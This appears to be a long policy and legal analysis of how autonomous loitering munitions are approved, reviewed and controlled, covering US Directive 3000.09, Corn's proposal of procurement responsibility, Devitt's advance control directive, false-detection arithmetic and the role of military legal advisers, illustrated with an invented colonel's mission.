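- The armed forces intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon.
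- It is an operator-supervised weapon that attacks objects rather than people, to defend a base with personnel or a crewed vehicle or ship against a sudden or massed attack.
- It is an operator-supervised weapon that attacks objects to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels.
- It uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a radar.

None of these exemptions fits the munitions in the invented case, assuming no earlier approval covers them. They select their own targets, are used to seek out and attack those targets rather than to defend anything, and carry explosives. Before formal development could begin, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering would have to approve them, as would the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before any unit received them, the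 under secretary for policy and the vice chairman would have to approve them again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

At the development stage, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they must see a completed legal review, tests under realistic conditions, adequate training, and a system for noticing later changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". According to the Congressional Research Service, a fiscal year 2026 law requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

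The exemptions for defensive weapons make sense for much the same reasons that the Phalanx is accepted. An operator is watching, the weapon attacks only objects, and something heading straight for a base or ship is more likely to be a threat than a vehicle on a road. The risk is still not negligible, because a base may be near a town or an airport.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is easier to misuse. The army could avoid the senior review by buying the same munitions for use only against vehicles that an operator has selected, even if a small software change would let them find and attack targets on their own. To prevent this, the directive requires officials to document why a weapon is exempt. Combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or a field such as space, must not let anyone use or modify an exempt weapon outside the exemption without specific approval.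 These commanders must also use every weapon consistently with its testing, training and approval. If the colonel let the munitions choose their own targets during a battle, this would break American policy even if the strike was lawful.

The directive excludes some systems, including cyber weapons, mines, and autonomous systems that are not weapons. Corn, however, calls the anti-personnel mine "quintessentially autonomous".

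### The revision that the president ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) ordered a new version of the directive by 3 September and requires a further review every year. The deadline has passed, but no revised version appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide. Congress may know more, since the secretary must tell its defence committees about any change within 30 days.

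The memorandum offers conflicting evidence about what the new version will contain. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A procedure that requires three approvals before development and three more before fielding is an obvious candidate for cuts. But the memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. It orders officials to submit, within 120 days, standard methods for testing AI.

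One provision that bears directly on the changed-software version requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If this works, a manufacturer could no longer quietly send out an update that makes the munitions attack trucks. The provision would not help if an official in Washington approved the update and nobody told the colonel.

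Others want more precise rules. Just Security would update the directive's definitions rather than replace them. In Congress, a defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The department would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. The bill also refers to human judgement but, like the directive, does not specify what it would involve. A law would be harder to relax than a directive, which the department can rewrite itself.

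### When a software change makes a review obsolete

An approval covers the weapon the reviewers examined. If engineers retrain its target-recognition software on new images, the casing and warhead stay the same, but the weapon may attack different things. A review can also go out of date without any change to the software. The enemy might start using decoys, or local farmers might buy a model of truck that looks like a missile launcher from above.

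Armies have good reasons to update their weapons often. The directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms to correct faults. Each correction may introduce a new fault, but if every update needed a complete review, troops might spend months using a version with a known defect.

The directive requires new tests after any change to a weapon that has passed its initial operational testing, but a new senior review only if the change is substantial. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a more mechanical rule for military systems in general, though it leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. Each autonomous system would go on a registry, and a "legal interlock" would apply the rules of engagement before the system acted. If the system learned something new without authorisation, it could lose its registration.

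| Trigger | Consequence | Would it catch the faulty update? |
|---|---|---|
| Any change after initial operational testing (Department of Defense) | New tests of critical safety features | Probably, if the tests include enough civilian vehicles |
| Algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or enemy countermeasures that differ substantially from those in the approval (Department of Defense) | New senior review before development and again before fielding | Only if somebody recognises the change as substantial |
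| Signs from monitoring that the design or surroundings have changed (Department of Defense) | More tests where necessary | Perhaps, but possibly only after a mistaken attack |
| A learning update without authorisation (*Law at the Speed of AI*) | Possible loss of registration | No, if an official authorised it |

The word "substantially" is the weak point in the American rule. Engineers might call an update minor because they changed very little code, even if the error rate rose from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. It would be safer to test every update and use the results to decide whether the old approval still holds.

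A fairly small test could catch a change this large. If the testers ran 50 civilian vehicles past the updated munitions and blocked the update if there were two or more mistakes, they would catch the faulty update about 97 per cent of the time. They would also block a harmless update, with the error rate still at 1 in 100, about 9 per cent of the time, which seems tolerable. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. The testers would need about 1,500 vehicles to distinguish an error rate of 1 in 100 from 2 in 100 with a 5 per cent risk of error either way. Tests on that scale would probably have to rely on simulation, which the directive encourages.

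The directive doesn't require any review of decision-support systems unless they count as weapons or parts of weapons. If the Pentagon adopted CSIS's proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon system, and a person still chose each target, the software would presumably count as semi-autonomous. It would then need a legal review and tests but no senior approval, which seems a reasonable compromise. Article 36 may already apply to some of this software, because it covers any new "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, though a government could argue that a ranked list of vehicles is neither a means nor a method.

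For this software, a good trigger for a new review would also cover changes in how people use it. Suppose an officer has ten minutes to check each vehicle on the list, and then a new commander cuts this to 20 seconds. The software is the same, but the officer can no longer do much more than approve its recommendations, so the human check that the earlier review relied on has almost disappeared.

### Corn's case for putting the burden on procurement

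Corn concludes that the decisive work of ensuring autonomous weapons are used lawfully must happen during development and procurement, and he would place much more of the burden on the people who develop and buy them. He describes soldiers as autonomous weapon systems themselves, because they reason independently and sometimes break the law. The law accepts this risk because commanders train soldiers, shape the culture of their units and punish misconduct. Commanders cannot influence an autonomous weapon's reasoning in this way, so they have to take its judgement largely on faith. Corn compares the weapon to a replacement soldier straight from basic training, except that even a new recruit soon picks up the unit's standards.

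He would therefore require more confidence in the weapon than in a soldier. He thinks software is easier to examine and debug than a person, whose dangerous flaws can stay hidden until it is too late. His example is Robert Bales, an American sergeant who massacred Afghan villagers in 2012. This view of software is rather optimistic, since engineers often cannot explain why a trained neural network mistook one image for another. But they can run the same software through thousands of trials, which is impossible with a person.

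Corn also proposes a new form of criminal liability, which he calls "procurement responsibility". If a weapon violated the law of armed conflict and the procurement process had been objectively inadequate to prevent this, the official who approved the weapon would be responsible for the violation. Responsibility would not shift to technicians or legal advisers. Corn hopes that the threat of punishment would make officials more cautious. He concedes that command responsibility in its current form cannot support this liability, because procurement officials rarely command anyone.

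The proposal fits the false-rate version quite well. If the procurement officials accepted the test report without checks that would have exposed the false figure, they contributed more to the danger than the colonel did. The proposal also fits the changed-software version if they had no procedure for testing updates. But in the heavy-traffic and wider-area versions, the officials did nothing wrong. The munitions made mistakes at the tested rate, and an officer's decision about where to send them raised the chance of a mistaken attack from 18 to 87 per cent.

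Corn expects battlefield commanders to have little influence over whether an autonomous weapon complies with the law. He mainly means machines with something like human reasoning, which he did not expect armies to be able to buy in the foreseeable future. His claim is much less convincing for munitions that search for one kind of vehicle in an area an officer has chosen. He also reads the 2012 version of the American directive as requiring weapons that can exercise judgement comparable to a human's. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise judgement themselves, so it leaves more of the burden on them than he suggests.

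The main objection to his proposal is that it could weaken command. If the colonel knows that an official in the capital will answer for the munitions, the colonel has less reason to ask about traffic or recent updates. The colonel may also treat the approval as permission to attack, even though the official cannot see the road that afternoon or call off the launch.

The strength of this objection depends on whether commanders would remain liable, and Corn is inconsistent on this. In one passage he would apply the doctrine to procurement officials "and not only to fielding commanders", but in others he says that the focus must shift away from field commanders. He is clear that commanders who intend to break the law remain responsible. If states made procurement officials liable without reducing commanders' liability, the colonel would have as much reason to be careful as before.

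Procurement officials would still be hard to prosecute. Under the American procedure, officials from four offices take part in the two senior approvals, and each could claim to have relied on the others. Corn's test of what was objectively foreseeable would also punish negligence, and Spadaro considers punishing negligence unfair even for commanders. A more cautious law could reserve prison for officials who approved a weapon they knew had a serious defect, and leave careless officials to disciplinary action or dismissal.

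## What a commander checks before giving up control

In the hypothetical case, officials have approved the munitions and lawyers have set limits on their use before the unit receives them. The colonel still has to decide whether to release them on a particular afternoon. The think tank CNAS (2021) considers combat the stage where autonomy raises the most acute legal and moral questions, and has proposed seven principles for using autonomous functions there.

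For American forces, the main rule on this decision is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must do so with "appropriate care". They must also follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when its troops may attack).

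### What appropriate care requires

The directive does not define appropriate care. The phrase also appears in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States developed and 32 states endorsed in 2023. The declaration, which is not legally binding, calls on states to ensure that personnel take appropriate care when they develop, deploy or use military AI. It also calls for enough training that people who use or approve a system understand its limits and do not trust it too readily.

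West (2024), a Canadian legal scholar who spent ten years in the army, examines the phrase "appropriate care" in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*. By then 54 states had endorsed the declaration, and Canada was helping to lead a working group on putting its accountability principles into practice. She points out that the phrase is not a term in the law of armed conflict or in international criminal law. On her reading, it requires commanders and operators to make conscious decisions about a system in its context. They should base those decisions on how the system works, their training on it, what they know about the target and its surroundings, and what the law requires.

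The colonel would need to know, among other things, how often the munitions mistake a truck for a target, how much traffic the staff expects, and whether the major has trained with the current software.

West reaches this reading by comparing two rival standards. Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how much people must direct a weapon's use of force. The United States has called the focus on that term "misplaced" and prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". But scholars looking for common ground among supporters of meaningful human control find that these supporters want informed decisions, accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, trained users and predictable weapons. The American standard requires much the same. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a person must take part at the moment of attack. The declaration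 uses neither phrase and leaves that question open.

West thinks appropriate care matches what the law already expects of unit commanders. If so, appropriate care adds no new legal duty, but it may still matter to an inquiry. A colonel who never asked about the error rate might escape prosecution, but the army could still relieve the colonel of command for falling short of appropriate care.

The standard's vagueness is a weakness. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the current directive kept the 2012 version's phrase about appropriate human judgement without clearing up its ambiguities, and the same criticism applies to appropriate care. West argues that armed forces should fill the gap with their own doctrine. She says commanders who will be legally liable for a system need predictability, training and discipline before they rely on it.

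The overdue revision of the directive could change the standard. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary in June 2026 to ask how the department would limit the risks if a new version reduced testing or commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He said the existing directive ensures, among other things, that these weapons operate within geographical limits and allow for termination. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the "compressed" timetable also worried him. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises clear lines of accountability, so the basic duty of care will probably survive, though the revision may remove the detailed checks.

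### Which checks are binding

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind commanders in every country's army. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 binds American personnel as internal policy. Most of the other documents that set out checks for commanders are advice or proposals.

Australia's System of Control is one of the more complete frameworks. Australia presented it to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in 2019, and Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* lists it among the group's non-binding working papers. Devitt (2023) summarises it in *Meaningful Human Command*. Control begins with law, policy and design, and continues through testing, legal review and training. The government and senior officers then give strategic guidance and choose weapons. Next, the government approves a deployment and the military completes its preparations. Finally, commanders decide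 to use force under targeting permissions, operating parameters and rules of engagement. The military must keep an auditable record of decisions and can evaluate any stage afterwards.

The colonel chooses the 30 square kilometres and 40 minutes in the final stage, and that choice depends on the work of everyone involved earlier. If a tester reports a false error rate, the colonel may follow every later procedure correctly and still release a dangerous weapon.

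Opinio Juris' *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (2024) supports this approach because most military AI policy goes straight from broad principles to technical practice. Such policy generally lacks a legal standard for measuring performance and a structure that shows where each principle applies. The System of Control provides much of the structure, but it does not give the colonel a maximum error rate or a maximum number of civilian vehicles. Somebody still has to set those limits for each weapon and mission.

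Two other sets of tools are more useful to the people who build and buy systems. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which Devitt and three colleagues wrote for Australia's defence science agency in 2021, groups its questions under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. The Pentagon's 2023 Responsible AI toolkit takes project teams through a similar assessment. Using the toolkit is voluntary, but Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's underlying ethical principles and its Responsible AI strategy. A colonel is unlikely to work through either set of tools before a mission, but a good assessment would produce a list of known faults that the colonel could read.

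### Devitt's advance control directive

Devitt proposes that commanders prepare an advance control directive before launch, in which they set out and accept what a system may do while people cannot intervene. She wants to solve three problems: one person may have to oversee many systems at once, some systems act too fast for anyone to follow, and others act so slowly that their operators stop paying attention. She would have commanders do their careful reasoning beforehand because it takes time.

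The preparation would involve lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced officers as well as the commander. In simulations they would slow fast systems down, and speed slow ones up, until people could judge each decision. Devitt suggests nine contents for the finished document:

- a general description of the system, including its range, sensors and vulnerabilities
- the conditions it can work in, such as terrain and weather
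- the types of mission the document authorises, and their limits
- legal obligations and other rules
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for what, separating functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised
- safety procedures
- plans for handling and recovering damaged equipment
- the records the system must keep of its own processes and its surroundings

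The mission limits would restrict the 12 munitions to attacking air-defence vehicles within an area of 30 square kilometres for 40 minutes, plus any limit on traffic from the legal review. The section on risk would be less familiar to most officers. The colonel would have to write down, for instance, that one mistaken attack in five missions was acceptable and one in every mission was not. That record would make it much harder to claim afterwards that nobody had thought about the danger.

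Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Directives appeared in the 1970s, when patients wanted to refuse treatments such as tube feeding near the end of life. They let someone make a binding decision about serious future events without being able to take part when the events happen. A signature alone isn't enough, because misleading or insufficient information can undermine a directive. A directive carries more legal weight if the patient discussed it with experts repeatedly and in depth. Devitt likewise concludes that commanders who sign based on partial information are not fully responsible for what follows. This would apply to the colonel who received a false error rate.

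But she also warns that advance care directives often fail. They have shown some benefit, for example for people with dementia and for elderly patients in New York during the Covid-19 pandemic, but she finds a lot of evidence that they are not linked to the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and patients find it very hard to discuss every combination of disease, prognosis and treatment in enough depth. She thinks anyone planning to use autonomous systems in a confusing war should take this record seriously.

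Devitt replies that a machine is easier to plan for than a patient, because engineers can restrict it to a few functions and it cannot change its mind or depart from the actions the commander authorised. This is an advantage when the plan is good, but it makes a bad plan harder to correct. A doctor who reads a directive that plainly does not fit the patient's condition can ask the family or seek a second opinion, whereas a munition will keep following outdated instructions. The risk also falls on different people, since a patient's directive mainly affects the patient, but the truck driver never agreed to the colonel's. Devitt accepts that commanders may face less physical danger, though she notes that they could suffer moral injury, meaning lasting psychological harm from taking part in something they believe was wrong.

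The proposal is therefore most convincing for narrow tasks in predictable surroundings. Devitt's less controversial examples are robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and defences against cyber attacks. She argues that if using an autonomous weapon is justified, the commander should have to write down why, but she does not argue that any particular weapon is justified.

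### The checks they have in common

The binding American directive, the Australian working paper and Devitt's proposal cover many of the same points.

| Check | Directive 3000.09 | System of Control | Advance control directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Use must match the weapon's approval | Targeting permissions and directives | Authorised missions and their limits |
| Area and duration | The weapon must finish within the intended limits, stop or ask an operator | Operating parameters | Authorised missions and their limits |
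| Civilian presence | The law of war; designs must account for risks to non-targets | Rules of engagement and targeting directives | Legal obligations |
| Known failures | Realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests to identify limitations | Vulnerabilities and backups |
| Loss of communications | One of the failures to guard against | Safeguards from the design stage | The whole document assumes lost or absent contact |
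| Recall | Clear procedures for deactivation | Safeguards from the design stage | Safety procedures |
| Training | Certification of operators | Training and certification before deployment and use | Rehearsal in simulations |
| Records | Technology that relevant staff can audit | An auditable trail of decisions | Records for later review |

None of them has a separate item where the commander enters the expected number of civilians; they cover it through general references to the law. This is a serious omission, because traffic alone made the heavy-traffic version so dangerous.

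Limits on the target, area and duration are easier to write down, and software can enforce some of them. In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cherry and Johnson compare such limits to a Marine platoon's orders. The Marines choose how to carry out their mission, but they must stay within the law, the rules of engagement and their commander's intent. An autonomous system can likewise be programmed with geographical limits and conditions under which control returns to a person. Cherry and Johnson, both US military lawyers, conclude that existing law and American procedures are enough to ensure lawful use.

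The comparison between munitions and a platoon of Marines works well for the boundary of the search area, which a munition may keep to more exactly, but less well for civilians. If Marines reached a road and found it full of refugees, they would realise that their orders didn't cover the situation. The munitions would carry on unless engineers had given them a way to detect it. The colonel should also check which mode the weapon is in, since Just Security notes that some weapons are semi-autonomous only by doctrine.

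A working paper from the United Nations (2019) expert group's discussions explains that limits can never remove all the risk, because every autonomous weapon interacts with its surroundings and is therefore somewhat unpredictable. Restricting its task, area, operating time and environment might reduce this to some extent, but image recognition based on machine learning makes the weapon less predictable. The paper treats human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon as absolute minimum requirements, and adds that "even that is no panacea". The colonel should therefore find out before launch whether a recall is possible and how long it takes. If a munition hits a vehicle eight seconds after choosing it, and an operator needs 15 seconds to notice a mistake and react, the recall will come too late to save the driver.

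The colonel must also decide what the munitions will do if they lose contact with the operator. Khachatryan's *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* recommends that systems fall back on a cautious mode, such as surveillance only, when conditions are uncertain. For the munitions, this could mean circling without attacking until contact returned or their time limit expired, but an enemy could then prevent an attack by jamming the radio link. If they kept attacking instead, jamming would prevent the operator from calling them off. The cautious setting seems clearly better near a busy road, but the colonel might reasonably let the munitions keep attacking over an empty desert.

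### How many of the detections will be false

To see the effect of traffic, suppose there are 4 air-defence vehicles in the area. The munitions recognise 95 per cent of real targets and wrongly identify 1 per cent of civilian trucks as targets. With 200 trucks, as in the heavy-traffic version, the colonel should expect 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 true detections and 200 × 0.01 = 2 false ones. About a third of all detections (2 out of 5.8) would be civilian trucks.

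Suppose the colonel redraws the area to leave out the main road, or waits until the road is quiet, and this leaves the same 4 targets but only 20 trucks. The expected number of false detections falls to 0.2, about 5 per cent of all detections, even though the weapon is no more accurate.

These figures assume that each vehicle passes under the sensors once, that the error rates from testing hold during the mission, and that the munitions attack everything they identify as a target. They are averages over many similar missions. The 87 per cent chance of at least one mistake also assumes that mistakes are independent, which the averages do not. If one common model of truck causes most of the errors, many missions might pass without any and then one might produce six.

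Changing the assumptions can make a large difference:

| Situation | True detections | False detections | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 targets, 200 trucks | 3.8 | 2.0 | 34% |
| 4 targets, 20 trucks | 3.8 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 1 target, 20 trucks | 0.95 | 0.2 | 17% |
| No targets, 20 trucks | 0 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 4 targets, 20 trucks, fog raises the false rate to 5% | 3.8 | 1.0 | 21% |
| 4 targets, 20 trucks, ten independent looks at each | 4.0 | 1.9 | 32% |

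If the air-defence vehicles left an hour ago, anything the munitions attack will be the wrong target. The colonel should therefore ask how old the intelligence is, even though its age doesn't affect the weapon's accuracy.

The row with ten looks matters because 12 munitions circling for 40 minutes could easily scan the same truck several times. If every look carried a separate 1 per cent risk, the quiet road would be almost as bad as the busy one. Repeated looks probably produce similar results, so the true figure should be lower. The colonel needs to know whether the testers measured errors per look or per vehicle. If the rate is per look, a shorter mission reduces the risk.

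Tighter limits may also leave out some real targets. If the smaller area held 3 targets and 20 trucks, about 7 per cent of detections would be false, still far below 34 per cent. The colonel would have to judge whether the mission could succeed with one air-defence vehicle still working.

No fixed share of false detections makes an attack unlawful. Proportionality depends more on the expected number of mistaken attacks, how many people each might kill, and how valuable the targets are. But under the rule on precautions, the colonel would struggle to justify attacking at once if waiting an hour would cut the expected number of mistaken attacks from 2 to 0.2 with no military disadvantage.

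### Why good checklists can still fail

Devitt is concerned that decisions with ethical or legal consequences could become box-ticking, with people filling in the form without thinking. She also expects armed forces to build up a library of advance control directives, so that only the first one for each weapon takes much work. This would save time, but it would encourage staff to copy the last directive and change the date. In the changed-software version, a copied directive would still give the old error rate.

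Time pressure makes this worse. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on the Israeli army's use of Lavender, software that helped identify people as targets in Gaza. Based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, he reported that personnel approved its recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military disputes the reporting and describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, argued that the case shows that a clear written procedure is needed, whichever account is right. But a written procedure would not solve the problem the officers described if personnel had only 20 seconds to follow it.

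The tests may also not have resembled the battlefield, where the munitions may face jamming, decoys and degraded communications all at once. If fog raised the false rate from 1 to 5 per cent, the expected number of mistakes would be five times as high, even on the quiet road. Simulation can help. Devitt describes a method for an American wargame that feeds players inaccurate sensor readings and delayed or corrupted messages. When subordinates receive bad data, they carry out orders in ways their commander did not intend. An exercise like this could show the colonel how the plan might go wrong, but only in ways its designers thought to include.

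Commanders can also misread the system's confidence scores. In Devitt's example, a sensor on an unmanned ground vehicle reports 95 per cent confidence that the object ahead is an enemy truck. The score measures how well the image fits what the model learnt in training. It may be reliable in good light with familiar objects, but the "truck" might be a cardboard cut-out the enemy made to fool the sensor, or fog might make every vehicle look like a truck.

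Even without decoys or fog, a score that was accurate in testing can mislead if real targets are rarer on the battlefield. Suppose testers showed the munitions 100 air-defence vehicles and 100 civilian trucks, and the munitions made 95 true detections and 1 false one. About 99 per cent of detections would be correct. In heavy traffic, where trucks far outnumber air-defence vehicles, the same error rates would make only 66 per cent of detections correct. An officer who had seen only the test results could easily trust the munitions far too much.

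Devitt recommends training commanders in probability, and cites research suggesting that such training helps people decide faster when information is uncertain. She also recommends that staff present risks as a range and explain the data behind it. A range can make people hesitate, but before launch the colonel usually has time to do so.

### Three procedures from the Australian Army

The Cove's article is mainly about decision-support systems. In its example, a commander receives a recommendation from an ally's software at 2:47 a.m. The recommendation has a confidence score of 0.94, and the commander has 90 seconds to decide. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for that decision. The defence department's March 2026 AI policy requires that use be lawful, follow values-based principles and have proportionate controls, but it gives no operational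 procedure. The article therefore offers units several draft procedures, including five questions for the legal officer. Three of the other procedures could be adapted for the 12 munitions.

In the confidence call-and-response, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and a flag showing where its data came from. The commander acknowledges each item aloud before authorising the strike. In a shorter version for urgent cases, the commander signs a checklist of the four items. Hearing the model's name before the munitions were released could reveal that the software had been changed, provided that the colonel had the approved version's name to compare it with. But reading out "0.94" could make the score seem more reliable than it is. Reading out the expected number of mistaken attacks would be more useful.

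The bias flag marks recommendations from software that has training data of unknown origin, came from a partner, or was recently updated. It doesn't stop the strike, but it requires more documentation and may trigger a review afterwards. This makes sense when 90 seconds remain and the alternative is to ignore a real threat. It is too weak for the munitions, because the colonel would normally have time to ask for the new version's test results. An unexplained update should therefore block the launch until somebody provides them.

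The second-authority rule requires another person to approve any decision that crosses a set threshold, such as high estimated civilian harm or a recommendation that comes from a partner. The unit would specify that person's rank and the maximum delay. The heavy-traffic mission would presumably cross any sensible threshold. The rule helps most when the second person has separate information, such as live video of the road. Two officers who look at the same confidence score are likely to make the same mistake, and each may assume the other has checked more carefully. The Cove presents all of these procedures as drafts for units to try before their next exercise, and offers no trial results.

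## What the legal adviser does, and whose decision it remains

The colonel in the invented case can turn to a legal adviser for help interpreting the law of armed conflict. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available, "when necessary", to military commanders "at the appropriate level". The advisers help commanders decide how to apply the law and what to teach the troops about it. The 1949 Geneva Conventions contain no such rule. Canadian experts introduced it during preparatory talks in the early 1970s, according to *Role of legal advisers in armed forces* (1978). The ICRC's *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces* explains that the duty is now customary law in both civil wars and wars between states, so it also binds states that never joined the Protocol.

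Article 82 leaves much to each state. It doesn't require an adviser to have a law degree, and Boulanin and colleagues note that the negotiators took the word "qualified" out of the draft. Some states post advisers at almost every level of command and others only at large headquarters, so the colonel might have a lawyer in the same room or might have to call one at a distant headquarters over a radio link that the enemy can jam. The lack of an available adviser does not excuse a violation.

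### From the plan to the attack

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Legal Support to Joint Operations* (2018) describes the legal adviser's job. Advisers join at the start of planning, because the staff may otherwise waste time on an option that turns out to be unlawful. They identify what the law permits as well as what it forbids, take part in wargames, compare the legal risks of each option, read the final order and write its legal annex. At the first planning meeting for the 12 munitions, when the boundary of the search area is still easy to move, an adviser could point out that an area with a main road in it will be hard to justify.

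Advisers also help to draft requests for rules of engagement, though in the British system commanders are responsible for the rules. A separate targeting directive lists the approved kinds of target. Together, the rules and the directive establish who may approve an attack and whether that person may delegate the power further. The colonel's adviser should check both points before the colonel lets the major decide whether to release the munitions.

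For a planned strike, a British legal adviser normally sits with a targeting specialist and a policy adviser on a board that clears the target. Troops already in combat don't need a board or a formal estimate of civilian harm, but they must still take precautions.

The adviser should also distinguish law from policy. A commander can ask superiors to relax a policy. For example, if the reviewers approved the munitions only for places with no more than 25 civilian vehicles, a senior official might be able to raise that limit. But nobody in the chain of command can waive the legal duty to take feasible precautions.

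The commander makes the decision at every stage. American military lawyers, known as judge advocates or JAGs, have a saying, "JAGs advise; commanders decide," which Zachary West (2026) quotes in *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers*, a paper for the advocacy group Protect Democracy. An adviser who thinks the commander is about to break the law can say so, suggest a lawful alternative and consult lawyers at a higher headquarters, but cannot veto the attack.

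### Advice on attacks that nobody has chosen yet

Because the munitions have no target at launch, the legal advice has to cover every attack that the colonel's limits would allow, and the adviser needs to study more than pictures of one building.

An average can be misleading here. Suppose 3 of the 30 square kilometres are a market town, the rest is empty farmland, and one air-defence vehicle is equally likely to be anywhere in the area. Destroying it in the farmland would harm no civilians, but destroying it in the town would kill 15. The average is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 civilian deaths, which a commander might accept for an important target. But the attack has a one in ten chance of killing 15 civilians, and munitions that work correctly would still carry it out in the town, because the vehicle is a real target.

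It is unclear whether a court would weigh the launch as a whole, with its 1.5 expected deaths, or the strike beside the market on its own. The adviser can avoid the problem by recommending that the colonel exclude the town from the search area.

Boulanin and colleagues suggest six things that an adviser would probably need to know:

- how many civilians are likely to be near the target or in the area
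- the weapon's range, route and method of navigation
- how long the mission will last
- what the weapon can attack, and with what means
- whether a target could stop being a military objective during the mission
- whether changes in the surroundings would require a new assessment of proportionality

For the 12 munitions, the adviser would also need the technical facts the colonel checks, including the error rate, the approved software version and what the munitions do if they lose contact.

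The most useful advice would set conditions. The adviser might tell the colonel that the release would be lawful if the weapon runs the approved software, the town is excluded, no more than 25 civilian vehicles are expected, and the release comes before a nearby school closes at three o'clock. If any of these conditions changed, the colonel would have to ask again. This is more work than approving a single target, and some of the experts whom Boulanin and colleagues consulted worried about overburdening advisers. An adviser in the field may have no time to call an engineer, so Boulanin and colleagues recommend technical training as well as legal education.

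States disagree about whether an adviser must remain available after launch. Some would decide case by case, while others consider it best practice to have one throughout the mission. Keeping an adviser available makes most sense when somebody can still recall the weapon, because there is still a decision to advise on.

### Ninety seconds to decide, thirty to advise

The legal officer has far less time to advise in The Cove's example, only 30 of the commander's 90 seconds. The ally's software recommends one of seven targets on a list that the headquarters has worked on since the previous shift. Allied analysts, whom the commander has never met, have spent 16 hours studying activity around that target.

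The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, and the legal officer answers after two seconds' thought. The commander then asks the allied analysts a question and authorises the strike, which goes as planned. The Cove calls this luck, because the commander had to improvise the procedure.

Its proposed remedy is a script of five questions, which the legal officer runs through while the commander acknowledges each one. The sample questions total about 75 words, so reading them aloud at an ordinary 150 words a minute would take all of the legal officer's 30 seconds and leave no time for answers. A unit using the script would have to shorten it or work through most of it beforehand.

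| Question | What the legal officer can do in seconds | What someone must settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Do we have enough evidence, apart from the AI, that this is a lawful target? | Confirm that live video matches the file | Check the allied analysts' evidence |
| Is the attack proportionate, given the estimate of civilian harm? | Compare a current estimate with a ceiling | Produce the estimate and decide how much harm this target could justify |
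| Where did the data come from, and does the recommendation carry any warnings? | Read out the warnings | Trace the data and attach the warnings |
| Do Australian rules of engagement allow the strike, whatever the ally's standard? | Confirm that the target belongs to an approved class | Compare the two countries' rules |
| What would you ask if you had ten more seconds? | Name the most important missing fact | Decide when a missing fact should stop a strike |

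The fourth question is the easiest to settle in advance. Under British doctrine, forces apply coalition rules in addition to their own, and follow the most restrictive criteria where the rules conflict or cause confusion. A similar Australian instruction would have already answered the commander's question.

The first question is much harder. Nobody can check 16 hours of analysis in a few seconds, and a score of 0.94 can't replace that check because the same software produced it. But with only seven targets on the list, an Australian analyst and lawyer could have examined each one when it was added. The 90 seconds would then be enough to confirm that nothing had changed.

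The fifth question is useful because it gives the legal officer a chance to admit doubt, but only if the commander is prepared to let the target go. If the legal officer would ask whether a family still lives in the building, and nobody knows, the commander should normally not attack. The case for attacking is stronger if the target is about to fire on friendly troops.

The script would need changes for the 12 munitions. The first question can't be answered at launch because there is no target yet, and once a munition finds one, it may be too late to ask. But the colonel probably has hours before the launch, so there is little excuse for leaving any question until the final minute.

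### When the adviser is wrong

If the adviser wrongly tells the colonel that an attack is lawful, the colonel's legal position depends on what kind of mistake the adviser made.

If the adviser passed on a false error rate, the colonel can plead an honest mistake of fact, but a mistake about the law is usually no defence. Article 32 of the Rome Statute does not excuse people for not knowing that a type of conduct was a crime. If the adviser said that any truck in a war zone was a lawful target, and the colonel knowingly sent the munitions after civilian trucks, the colonel would still be guilty. The commentary in the American *Manual for Courts-Martial* likewise does not treat a lawyer's assurance that something is legal as a defence in itself.

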